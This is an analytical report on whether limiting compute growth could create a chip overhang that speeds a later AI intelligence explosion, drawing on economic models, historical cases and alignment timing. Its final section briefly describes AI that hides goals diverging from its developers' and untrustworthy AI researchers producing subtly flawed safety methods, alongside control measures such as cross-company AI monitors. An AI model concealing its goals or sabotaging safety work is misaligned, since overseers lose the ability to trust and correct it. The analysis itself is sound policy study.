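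AI researchers also have options that a washing-machine factory lacks, such as running smaller or better-chosen experiments. Industries tend to reorganise around whichever input becomes plentiful. This normally takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do so in days or weeks. He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce compute would hardly slow an explosion until AI labour was about five orders of magnitude greater than the human contribution.

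But the ceiling depends heavily on Davidson's choice to give labour and compute equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceilings are much lower. The table shows how many times faster software could improve than it does now if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no extra chips.

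| Elasticity | Labour and compute weighted equally | Compute given two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 (close to the manufacturing estimate) | 6 | 3 |
| 0.83 (the bottom of Davidson's range) | 32 | 8 |
| 0.87 (the AI Futures Project's default) | about 90 | 14 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 | 58 |

Davidson considers any ceiling below ten implausible, so he would probably respond to the last column by raising his estimate of the elasticity. That would be consistent, but his case depends heavily on a judgement about what unlimited talent could do with today's chips. Nobody has measured this, and he formed his judgement partly by talking to AI researchers.

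The weight on compute matters even if the elasticity is 1 and there is no ceiling. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, ten times as many AI researchers raise research effort only about 2.2-fold. An online summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, uses this weight and finds that fixed compute cuts the returns to software research (r) about threefold, to below 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r in three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9 before any such cut. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, so progress would slow as software improved. Forethought made a much smaller deduction for fixed compute, from 4 to 3. The size of this correction may largely determine whether the default trajectory contains an accelerating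 explosion.

Critics also doubt that better algorithms would relieve the shortage of experiments. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. A company can run twice as many experiments at the old level of quality, but it will also use the method to train a better model, and experiments that match the better model need as much compute as before. More efficient algorithms therefore don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, as Whitfill and Wu point out.

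Davidson replies that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if researchers needed those experiments, and he sees no sign that it did. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect support his premise. Total chip capacity has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute in training runs. The lack of a visible slowdown is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments well below full scale, but it is weaker evidence if larger training runs caused much of the measured algorithmic progress.

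Davidson put the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defined one as an increase in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware, so his estimate does not cover smaller bursts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still calls the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

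### Do better algorithms depend on more chips?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Epoch researchers estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this improvement by training small language models with and without various innovations. Most of the innovations improved training efficiency by a factor of less than two, and all of them together improved it by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an older design.

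Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found a likely explanation, which is that some improvements save more compute at larger scales. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind most language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance. It needed only a twenty-ninth to reach a better level, and if the trend continued to the training runs of 2023, it would need less than one three-hundredth. A later correction to how companies divide compute between larger models and more data also mattered more at large scale. These two changes make up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers can account for.

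A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing as companies used more chips, so someone comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would have recorded better algorithms every year, even in years without a new invention. This weakens Davidson's reply about near-frontier experiments, since some of the progress that continued while those experiments became scarcer may have come from larger training runs.

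Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this dependence could mean for an explosion. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T the compute used for training and C the capability of the resulting model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10 and A is 100. Capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and it stays at 100 even if AI researchers raise A to a million. If the company doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400. A software explosion could then produce many new algorithms but no better models until more chips arrived. If a government had allowed chips to accumulate during a software pause, those algorithms could become useful immediately.

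The actual dependence is probably weaker. Companies may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed stock of chips, whether human or AI, might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. An explosion on fixed hardware would then still be possible but would require a different line of research from the one that has worked so far.

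Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way. Their largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny compared with commercial systems. Their study stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent work on reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They also didn't test improvements in data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might be able to automate some of the production of training data. If so, software could improve with less reliance on larger training runs, although generating and testing data takes compute too.

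There is also evidence that researchers can invent useful methods with very few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations required almost no compute to develop, mostly because they only made the same calculations run faster, though some of these needed many chips to test. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight H100s, an AI chip common in the mid-2020s. The estimate is also about half for a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

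Barnett's results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they seem to. He measures the compute needed to invent a method, while they measure how much compute a company must use before it benefits from the method. The transformer took little compute to invent, but was most valuable in very large training runs. If governments stopped the stock of chips from growing, researchers could probably keep inventing methods, but companies would gain less from some of them.

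Barnett's estimates also probably understate the compute needed in practice, because they cover only the experiments reported in the original papers and leave out earlier failures and most later full-scale trials. The compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow algorithmic progress. Researchers might also miss methods that look useless until someone tries them at large scale.

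A compute-growth restriction would therefore probably slow software progress as well, though nobody knows by how much. This strengthens the case for restriction, because the deal would gain more time than one would calculate from chips alone, and developers would have built up less know-how to use if it collapsed. However, restricting chips would do less to stop people from inventing new algorithms. Barnett expects export controls to have little effect on the pace of algorithmic progress in rival countries, and the same reasoning applies to a secret project with a small stock of chips.

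### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists writing in September 2026, avoid having to choose an elasticity. They ask how much a slightly better AI model increases research effort, and how much this effort improves the next model. Progress counts as self-sustaining if it accelerates without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. This happens if:

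return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a value of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Past training runs suggest that the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 on this scale. The middle term must therefore be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

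The paper estimates the actual figure using data from Anthropic, whose models' scores have risen by 16 points since it released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. If AI gave them no advantage at the start of the period, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. To meet the 15 per cent threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

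The gap between 9 and 15 per cent depends on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly increase, which covers the whole process of developing a model. With the higher figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, so progress would already be self-sustaining.

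Other corrections would weaken the estimated feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per index point. Faster work by engineers also raises research effort less than proportionally, because research needs chips as well as people. And research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. On balance, the feedback was probably still too weak to sustain acceleration in mid-2026, but these data aren't enough to determine by how much.

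Much of this evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Besides the fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says its model Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Lines of code may grow much faster than useful discoveries. The comparisons of research decisions are more relevant because they concern the choice of experiments, which Davidson hopes will compensate for scarce compute.

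Cunningham and colleagues also describe an experiment by METR that tested whether more AI labour produces more progress. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that each 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 of their labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. The agents' results are only suggestive because they come from a single run. But if other research is similar, a company that used a stockpile of chips to run many more copies of such agents would soon gain little from doing so. More capable agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

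AI might also speed up some parts of research but barely affect others. Suppose two steps in training a model each take half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half the original compute, and further progress would have to wait for human researchers to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary bursts of progress growth spurts. A default trajectory with several short spurts would be harder to manage than steady progress, but it would give people more time to react than a single explosion.

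### How fast will the stock of chips grow?

The supply of compute affects both how AI develops by default and how large a stockpile a failed deal would leave. The total capacity of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Money may limit this growth, because AI companies pay for much of their compute with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect. In the longer run, spending on AI can't keep growing much faster than the whole economy. Electricity and local opposition may also limit the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

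AI could loosen some of these limits by bringing in revenue that pays for chips. The chips help to produce more capable models, which bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than one that works through algorithms alone.

Whitfill and colleagues have estimated how a slowdown in compute would affect AI progress. Their model, in which METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, implies that for any fixed set of algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They checked this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes that use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope for both families explained about 90 per cent of the variation within families, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off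 somewhat for the largest models.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, as reported in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI reaches a 50 per cent success rate on month-long software tasks in 2029 if compute keeps growing at its earlier rate, and in 2033 with the slowdown. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed has to happen after growth slows. The dates are based on a period when time horizons doubled about every seven months, so the length of the delay is more informative than the dates.

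Even these delays may be overestimates, since the model assumes that extra researchers can't replace compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, expected limits on compute to slow progress only "somewhat", since more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for AI that can do month-long tasks.

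Slower growth in chips would also weaken Davidson's warning about the stockpile. At the recent rate, the stock of chips would grow about 36-fold in three years, rather than roughly 100-fold as in the Plan A forecast he uses. By his rule, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would then take a month rather than two weeks. If shortages of power and money slowed growth to twofold a year, the explosion would take about 12 weeks.

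## Historical evidence on whether held-back technologies catch up in a jump

The idea that delay could make AI progress more sudden is older than the dispute over Plan A. It began as a claim about what would happen if AI software proved hard to write, and later became an argument against slowing AI on purpose. Its proponents made different assumptions about where the chips would come from, and whether the argument counts for or against a limit on compute depends largely on those assumptions.

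### From Moore's law to the case against a pause

By 2010, several well-known AI researchers had predicted human-level AI before 2060, based on the falling price of computers. According to Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), these researchers expected processing power beyond that of a human brain to be cheap within a few decades, and the software to follow within about two more.

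The step from cheap hardware to working software is doubtful. Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Progress might depend on rare insights that don't come faster with more researchers.

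Shulman and Sandberg then compared two cases. If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI appears as soon as someone can afford a big enough computer. Its builders have few spare machines for extra copies, so this early intelligence explosion should be gradual, limited at first by how fast hardware improves. If the software is hard to develop, computers keep improving for years before anyone succeeds. The builders can then run many copies, or much faster ones, immediately, so this later explosion should be sharp.

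In Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, AI is delayed by the difficulty of the problem rather than by a pause, while hardware keeps improving at the pace of Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years). Their assumption that the first human-level AI would use nearly all of its builders' computing power now looks doubtful, because training a modern language model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A company with enough chips to train a human-level AI could run many copies as soon as training ended, so even an early intelligence explosion might be less gentle than they expected.

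Sandberg drew two opposite lessons for policy. One was to remove obstacles to AI software early, while hardware was still scarce. The other was to prepare institutions for a late breakthrough, perhaps even by slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to. Sixteen years later, Davidson proposed something close to the second.

In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (reprinted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*) that the safest combination was for powerful AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early arrival made slow improvement more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". But the essay also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows.

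Later that year, Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, cited overhang as an argument against a deliberate pause. Most pause proposals did not restrict hardware, and Belrose thought real governments wouldn't either, because graphics chips have so many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because the compute that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

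Even if Belrose is right about the jump, the pause may not have done harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that people often don't specify whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance or just less helpful than it appears. By the rule Davidson uses, 16 times the compute would make an explosion about seven times as fast. Someone might accept that speedup in exchange for ten more years of preparation.

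### What has to be true for an overhang to build up

The first condition is that chips keep accumulating while the restriction lasts. Suppose a company owns 20,000 chips, and a cap on training runs lets it use at most 10,000 of them to train any one model. If its stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total chip capacity has lately done, it owns about 720,000 chips after three years. On the day the cap ends, it can start a training run about 70 times as large as the day before. If the government had instead stopped chip production, the company would still own 20,000 chips and could at most double the size of its runs right away. So the usual overhang argument applies to a cap on training runs but hardly at all to a limit on chip production.

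A cap might also slow the build-up of chips indirectly. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, which are chips made specially for AI, so a pause in AI should reduce investment in both. The pause would have less of an effect if companies could still earn money by serving existing models to more customers, because they would keep buying chips, which would be available for research when the pause ended.

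The other conditions concern timing. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, divides the growth of training runs into two phases. In the ramp-up, companies spend more on each run and also get more compute for their money. Once the leading company spends as much as it is willing to, runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Racing ahead now prevents a later jump only if the critical AI (AI powerful enough to transform the world) needs more compute than companies yet pay for and arrives after the ramp-up. If it arrives during the ramp-up, its developers can still multiply their spending, which leaves plenty of room for a jump, and the race has mostly made the critical AI arrive earlier.

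Gloor concluded that opponents of early limits needed more confidence that advanced AI would arrive late than anyone could justify. Gloor's reason was that slowing down too late could be disastrous, while slowing down too early might do little harm. A commenter on Altman's essay similarly objected that companies would have the most room to increase spending if advanced AI arrived very early.

But a company that discovers the critical AI in March can't turn a larger budget into a working data centre by April, although it might rent chips or divert some from its customers. Gloor's objection is therefore strongest if the explosion lasts for years. If it lasts for weeks, the number of chips already installed matters most.

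### What the spending surge does to Altman's argument

When Altman wrote, spending had hardly begun to ramp up. One estimate from April 2023 put the cost of a leading language model's final training run at about $40 million, a tiny fraction of the value of the largest technology companies. If powerful AI had arrived within a year or two, spending would still have been far below its limit.

Companies have since used much of that room, but doing so has weakened Altman's argument in another way. At Belrose's rate of improvement, a fixed budget buys only about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so for total capacity to grow 3.3-fold a year, spending on chips has to grow roughly 2.5-fold. Most of the growth therefore comes from money that AI attracts, and more capable models attract more of it. This means that speeding up AI enlarges the supply of chips rather than using up a supply that was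 coming anyway. Another commenter on the essay asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money to manufacture AI chips, as Altman later did.

The surge also makes Gloor's last condition easier to meet. If spending growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI has forecast for itself, and superintelligence comes in 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects without a deal, the ramp-up will have only just ended when the critical AI arrives. A software pause that let chips accumulate after that date would then create an overhang that would not exist by default. Altman's reason for hurrying has weakened since 2023, but the same reasoning is now a stronger objection to pausing software alone.

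### A cap that rises every year

A cap on compute can rise over time. One proposal from the earlier debate would have let the largest training runs grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every 18 months. A critic replied that the cap should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, because otherwise the gap between permitted and possible training runs would stay the same or widen. A wide gap would make it fairly easy for someone to break the rules and build a system far ahead of everyone else's.

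The proposed cap passes this test against Moore's law, since the cap doubles every 18 months and Moore's law implies doubling every two years. It fails badly against the recent growth of AI chips. The table shows the comparison over five years, in which the cap rises tenfold.

| What grows | Growth over five years | Size of the gap afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, at Belrose's rate | 4-fold | 0.4 times |
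| Moore's law, doubling every two years | about 6-fold | 0.6 times |
| AI chips, if growth slows to twofold a year | 32-fold | 3 times |
| AI chips, at the recent 3.3-fold a year | about 390-fold | 39 times |

The critic's explanation was that AI is moving from a small share of the world's computing to a large one. During the move, AI compute grows much faster than computing in general, but afterwards it can't. A cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would therefore create a huge overhang if governments imposed it in the middle of the move, but would slowly shrink the overhang if they imposed it at the end. Governments could also limit chip production. If the stock of chips then grew more slowly than the cap rose, the overhang would shrink every year the agreement lasted.

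Another participant thought it was a mistake to consider only policies that leave no overhang, because stopping people from exploiting an overhang might be easier than solving alignment in a hurry. This is a reasonable defence of a cap that governments can enforce, but the cap gives no protection if they stop enforcing it.

### Looking for jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which a held-back technology caught up in a jump. It searched several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which record a product's cost and output over time. It looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. A case counted as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth came from inputs that had improved in the meantime. AI Impacts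 also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War took industry away from racing cars, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but progress stopped again just short of the pre-war trend. Jet engines had been fairly easy to buy since about 1958, so the jump came some five years after it became possible. AI Impacts suggests that someone might have built such a car earlier if the record had mattered more.

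The graph that looked most like an overhang was for optical cables, which stalled and then caught up completely. AI Impacts excludes this case because the delay came from the technology itself. The next generation of cable needed three changes at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one. Excluding it makes sense when judging a pause imposed by governments. But Shulman and Sandberg were writing about delays that come from the technology itself, so the cables give their version of the argument some support, although the catch-up came from new designs rather than a stockpile of better inputs.

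Among the bans, American Prohibition provides very little evidence. Alcohol consumption was lower after 1933 than before 1920, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but AI Impacts could not find comparable figures for production costs. The restrictions on nuclear power were never lifted, so the evidence there is what people expect would happen if they were. Supporters of deregulation hope to cut construction costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

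AI Impacts concludes flatly that held-back technologies don't catch up in a jump, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Most of the several hundred graphs it searched contain no pause with an outside cause, so they can't show what follows one. The search doesn't provide the useful figure, which is the share of such pauses that ended in a jump, counting only cases where the inputs had kept improving. AI Impacts also looked for a return to the old trend, but a burst of AI progress could be dangerous long before it reached that trend.

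### The naval treaties

The most relevant case is the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which the original search missed and a reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed. Under the treaty, the leading naval powers limited their battleships. Unlike in motor racing, rival states had agreed to restrain a technology on which their security depended. The restraint was uneven, since the United States found ways to get better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its vessels and Japan eventually left. The treaty lapsed in 1936, and within a decade the United States had built an enormous fleet.

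The AI Impacts researcher then looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies. The American figures, and perhaps the Italian ones, seemed to show some catch-up growth, but those of the other great powers did not. A naval historian persuaded him not to trust the data, which mix warships with supply vessels and are in places wrong by a factor of about ten. The researcher also doubted that tonnage measures technological progress at all, since it mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on its navy given the threats it faces.

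The reader replied that aircraft carriers were the better measure. If each small escort carrier counts as 0.3 of a full-sized one, the American total rose from about 7 at the start of the war to about 61 in 1945. Aircraft had also improved greatly while the treaty kept fleets small, so each new carrier was a much better weapon than an earlier one would have been. Another participant objected that the United States was at war with Japan and would have built many ships in any case. Without the war, the end of the treaty would hardly have produced thirty full-sized carriers.

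Neither side of this exchange mentioned that the treaty limited the ships themselves, so it resembles a limit on chips more than a limit on software. In this comparison, aircraft design corresponds to algorithms. No country had a hidden fleet ready when the treaty ended, so shipyards had to build new ships, and rivals could watch them do it. Rough tonnage figures suggest that the American navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, or about 40 per cent a year. Even with the country mobilised for total war, that was far slower than the recent growth of AI chips. Chip factories could probably expand faster than shipyards, but the delay would still be much longer than a two-week explosion in AI capabilities.

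### How much this says about a technology that may improve itself

AI Impacts offers several reasons why jumps are rare, some mainly about domestic politics. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and later resumed them under strict guidelines, parts of which still apply. Bans also drive away investors and discourage students from entering the field.

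These reasons carry less weight for an agreement between rival powers, because a treaty can end when one party leaves, even if its supporters want to keep it. Even the domestic evidence is mixed. AI Impacts cites a study of close state referendums in which about 40 per cent of the policies were still in force a century later. And if a deal let companies continue serving customers on a growing stock of chips, the industry would keep both its investors and its engineers.

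The larger difference is in who does the work after a restriction ends. Racing drivers had jet engines in 1963, but people still had to design, build and test the cars, and a faster car didn't help them design the next one. In the software explosion Forethought describes, AI does the research itself, so a stockpile of chips would supply both the equipment and the workforce. None of the technologies AI Impacts examined could do its own research, so their slow recoveries are weak evidence that AI would recover slowly once it can do AI research. They are better evidence about a pause that ends before that point, when human researchers would still have to catch up.

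Even then, unused chips might not be enough for a jump. In an earlier note, AI Impacts asked how much weaker GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, progress comes mostly from compute, and developers could leap ahead as soon as a cap ended. If it would have been much weaker, developers learn what they need by building each generation in turn, so a pause in building larger models would also delay that learning. They would still have to build each generation after the pause, though they might do so quickly.

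The historical cases therefore give some reason to doubt that a technology would jump forward after an ordinary national ban ended. They are much weaker evidence about a treaty that collapses when AI can already do research and data centres are full of chips. The naval treaties are the closest precedent for that case, and they suggest that the size of any jump depends heavily on how much equipment has already been built when the agreement ends.

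## How the speed of an explosion interacts with what is known about alignment

If a deal fails when data centres are full of chips, an intelligence explosion could take a few weeks instead of a year. Losing those months matters less if people learned a lot about alignment while the deal lasted.

### Why a faster explosion seems more dangerous

Davidson's essay mostly assumes that a faster explosion is riskier. Kokotajlo gives reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One is that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. Engineers usually improve a product by using it, watching what breaks and repairing it. But an AI clever enough to notice that its goals differ from its developers' might hide the difference until it no longer needs to. Ordinary testing would then give no warning, and developers would need time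 to find other evidence.

Kokotajlo also expects delays to add up. Several new kinds of AI may come between today's systems and superintelligence, each with many training runs. Developers may sometimes have to stop, reassess and restart a run with a different design. He thinks three months is far too short for this process and that it will probably take more than a year. He doubts that even a decade would be enough with human researchers alone.

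Yet he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers could solve the problem in a few years if they thought 100 times as fast as people and were themselves aligned. So progress on alignment depends on the amount of research as well as the number of months. More chips can run more AI researchers, who might do the same alignment work in less time.

### If safety research speeds up too

A simple model separates these effects. Suppose the outcome of an explosion depends on how much people know about alignment by the end of it:

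final knowledge = K + q × M + h × T

K is what researchers know about alignment when the explosion starts. M is the amount of alignment research AI systems do during the explosion, and q is the share of it people can rely on. T is the length of the explosion in months, and h is how much people learn about alignment each month from their own checking and from tests that can't be sped up.

Suppose a stockpile of chips makes all AI research 25 times as fast, so that a year-long explosion takes two weeks. The AI systems working on alignment also get 25 times as much done per day but have a twenty-fifth of the time, so M stays the same. If h were zero and q didn't change, final knowledge would be the same at either speed, and speed alone would make no difference to safety.

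This symmetry argument is valid, but its assumptions are almost certainly false. One reason is that people would still have to check results and make decisions. Kokotajlo thinks people with fast AI assistants would adapt more quickly than people without them, but would still think at their usual speed. If a company's board needs a weekend to decide whether to halt a training run, the decision takes up about half a per cent of a year-long explosion but a seventh of a two-week one.

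Some tests also take calendar time. To find out whether an AI stays honest through three months of real work, a company has to wait three months. Capability research has waiting times too, and these would slow the explosion, as in the earlier example with five weeks of unavoidable delay. The symmetry therefore holds unless alignment depends more on slow steps than capability research does. It probably does, because researchers can usually tell from test scores within days that a training method is better, while a hidden failure may not affect any score.

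More chips also allow more AI researchers to run at once, but don't necessarily make each one think faster. A member of the AI Futures Project has suggested that adequate alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. Researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could do a century of thinking in a year, but only about four years of it in two weeks. A reader of Forethought's essay doubts that today's kind of AI would have even this speed advantage, because language models acquire deep new skills only through retraining, which is far slower than writing text. If so, AI might be slow at research that requires new concepts, and alignment seems to require more of them than tuning training algorithms does.

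The most serious asymmetry concerns trust, because developers would begin the explosion with AI researchers whose own alignment is still in doubt. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A relies first on control, which means keeping AI systems where they can't do much harm even if they are misaligned. AIs from other companies and countries watch their work and report anything suspicious to people. Human experts and AIs playing the part of misaligned systems attack the defences to find weaknesses. Developers use the first results to build AI researchers they can trust more, and only then hand over most of the alignment work.

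Each of these steps requires people to gather evidence and make a decision. In a two-week explosion, developers might have to hand over nearly everything on the first day. An untrustworthy AI could waste their time or, worse, give them false confidence by producing a safety method that looks sound but has a hidden flaw. In that second case, q in the model would be negative, and more research would make matters worse.

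The argument also assumes that companies keep the same share of their AI researchers on alignment. After a deal collapses, companies racing each other would be tempted to move these researchers to capability work, which would lower M. That danger comes from the race rather than the speed of the explosion, but a stockpile adds to it. Forethought expects more companies and countries to have enough chips and software for their own explosion as the 2030s go on.

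### A prepared fast explosion and an unprepared slow one

An example with invented numbers shows how speed and knowledge interact. Suppose developers need 100 points of alignment knowledge to make the final systems safe. Automated researchers contribute 60 points during the explosion, however long it lasts. People and slow tests add 2 points a month, or 24 points in a year but only 1 in two weeks. Developers would therefore need to start with 16 points if the explosion lasts a year and 39 if it lasts two weeks. People who start with more knowledge can also rely on more of the automated researchers' work, because they have better ways to check it.

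| Knowledge at the start | Share of AI work that people can rely on | Final knowledge after a one-year explosion | Final knowledge after a two-week explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little (20) | 25% | 59 | 36 |
| Some (50) | 50% | 104 | 81 |
| Much (80) | 75% | 149 | 126 |

The faster explosion lowers the score by 23 points in every row, but it changes the outcome only in the middle one, because developers who start with little knowledge fall short at either speed and those who start with much succeed at either speed. Davidson makes part of this point when he says that a faster explosion hardly matters to someone who already expects disaster. It also matters little to someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved. People who think the outcome is finely balanced have the most reason to fear a stockpile.

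The prepared two-week explosion is also much safer than the unprepared one-year explosion, ending with 126 points against 59. Much less preparation would be enough to make up for the lost time. In this example, each extra point at the start adds 1.5 points at the end, because knowing more also lets people rely on more of the AI researchers' work. About 15 extra points at the start would cancel the effect of the speed. If a deal raised starting knowledge from 20 to 40 points and then collapsed, the two-week explosion would end slightly better than the one-year explosion would have with no deal.

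If the collapse starts a race that leads companies to put only half as many AI researchers on alignment, the prepared two-week explosion ends with about 104 points instead of 126, which is barely enough.

### What a month of delay has to be worth

If a deal to restrict compute growth makes a later explosion faster, the time lost can't exceed how long the explosion would have lasted without the deal. If it would have lasted a year, then even an explosion that takes a day removes only about twelve months in which people could have studied alignment, while a three-year deal gives them 36 months beforehand. Whether they learn more overall depends on how much they learn in a month of the deal compared with a month of the explosion, when the systems they most need to understand exist.

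To break even, the deal's months must add at least as much knowledge as the lost months would have. If T is the length of the explosion with no deal, s is how many times faster it runs after the deal fails, and P is the length of the deal, then the break-even value of a month of the deal is:

T × (1 − 1/s) ÷ P

A value of 0.5 means that, in a month of the deal, people must learn half as much as they and their slow tests would have added in a month of the explosion. The table uses Davidson's figures for the growth of chips and their effect on speed. It leaves out the benefit of relying on more of the AI researchers' work. Including this benefit would lower the values.

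| Length of the explosion with no deal | Deal fails after 1 year | Deal fails after 3 years | Deal fails after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 years | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 6.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A deal that lets chips accumulate is likely to be worthwhile, even if it fails, if the explosion would have been fast anyway. But if compute bottlenecks would have stretched the transition over ten years, a deal that fails after three years does harm unless each month of the deal is more than three times as useful as each month it takes away from the transition. Davidson worries most about this second case.

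A deal that fails late leads to a far faster explosion, but each month of the deal has to accomplish less, because extra speed removes fewer and fewer months while each further year of the deal adds twelve. By this measure, the worst deal lasts just long enough for the first large batch of chips to arrive.

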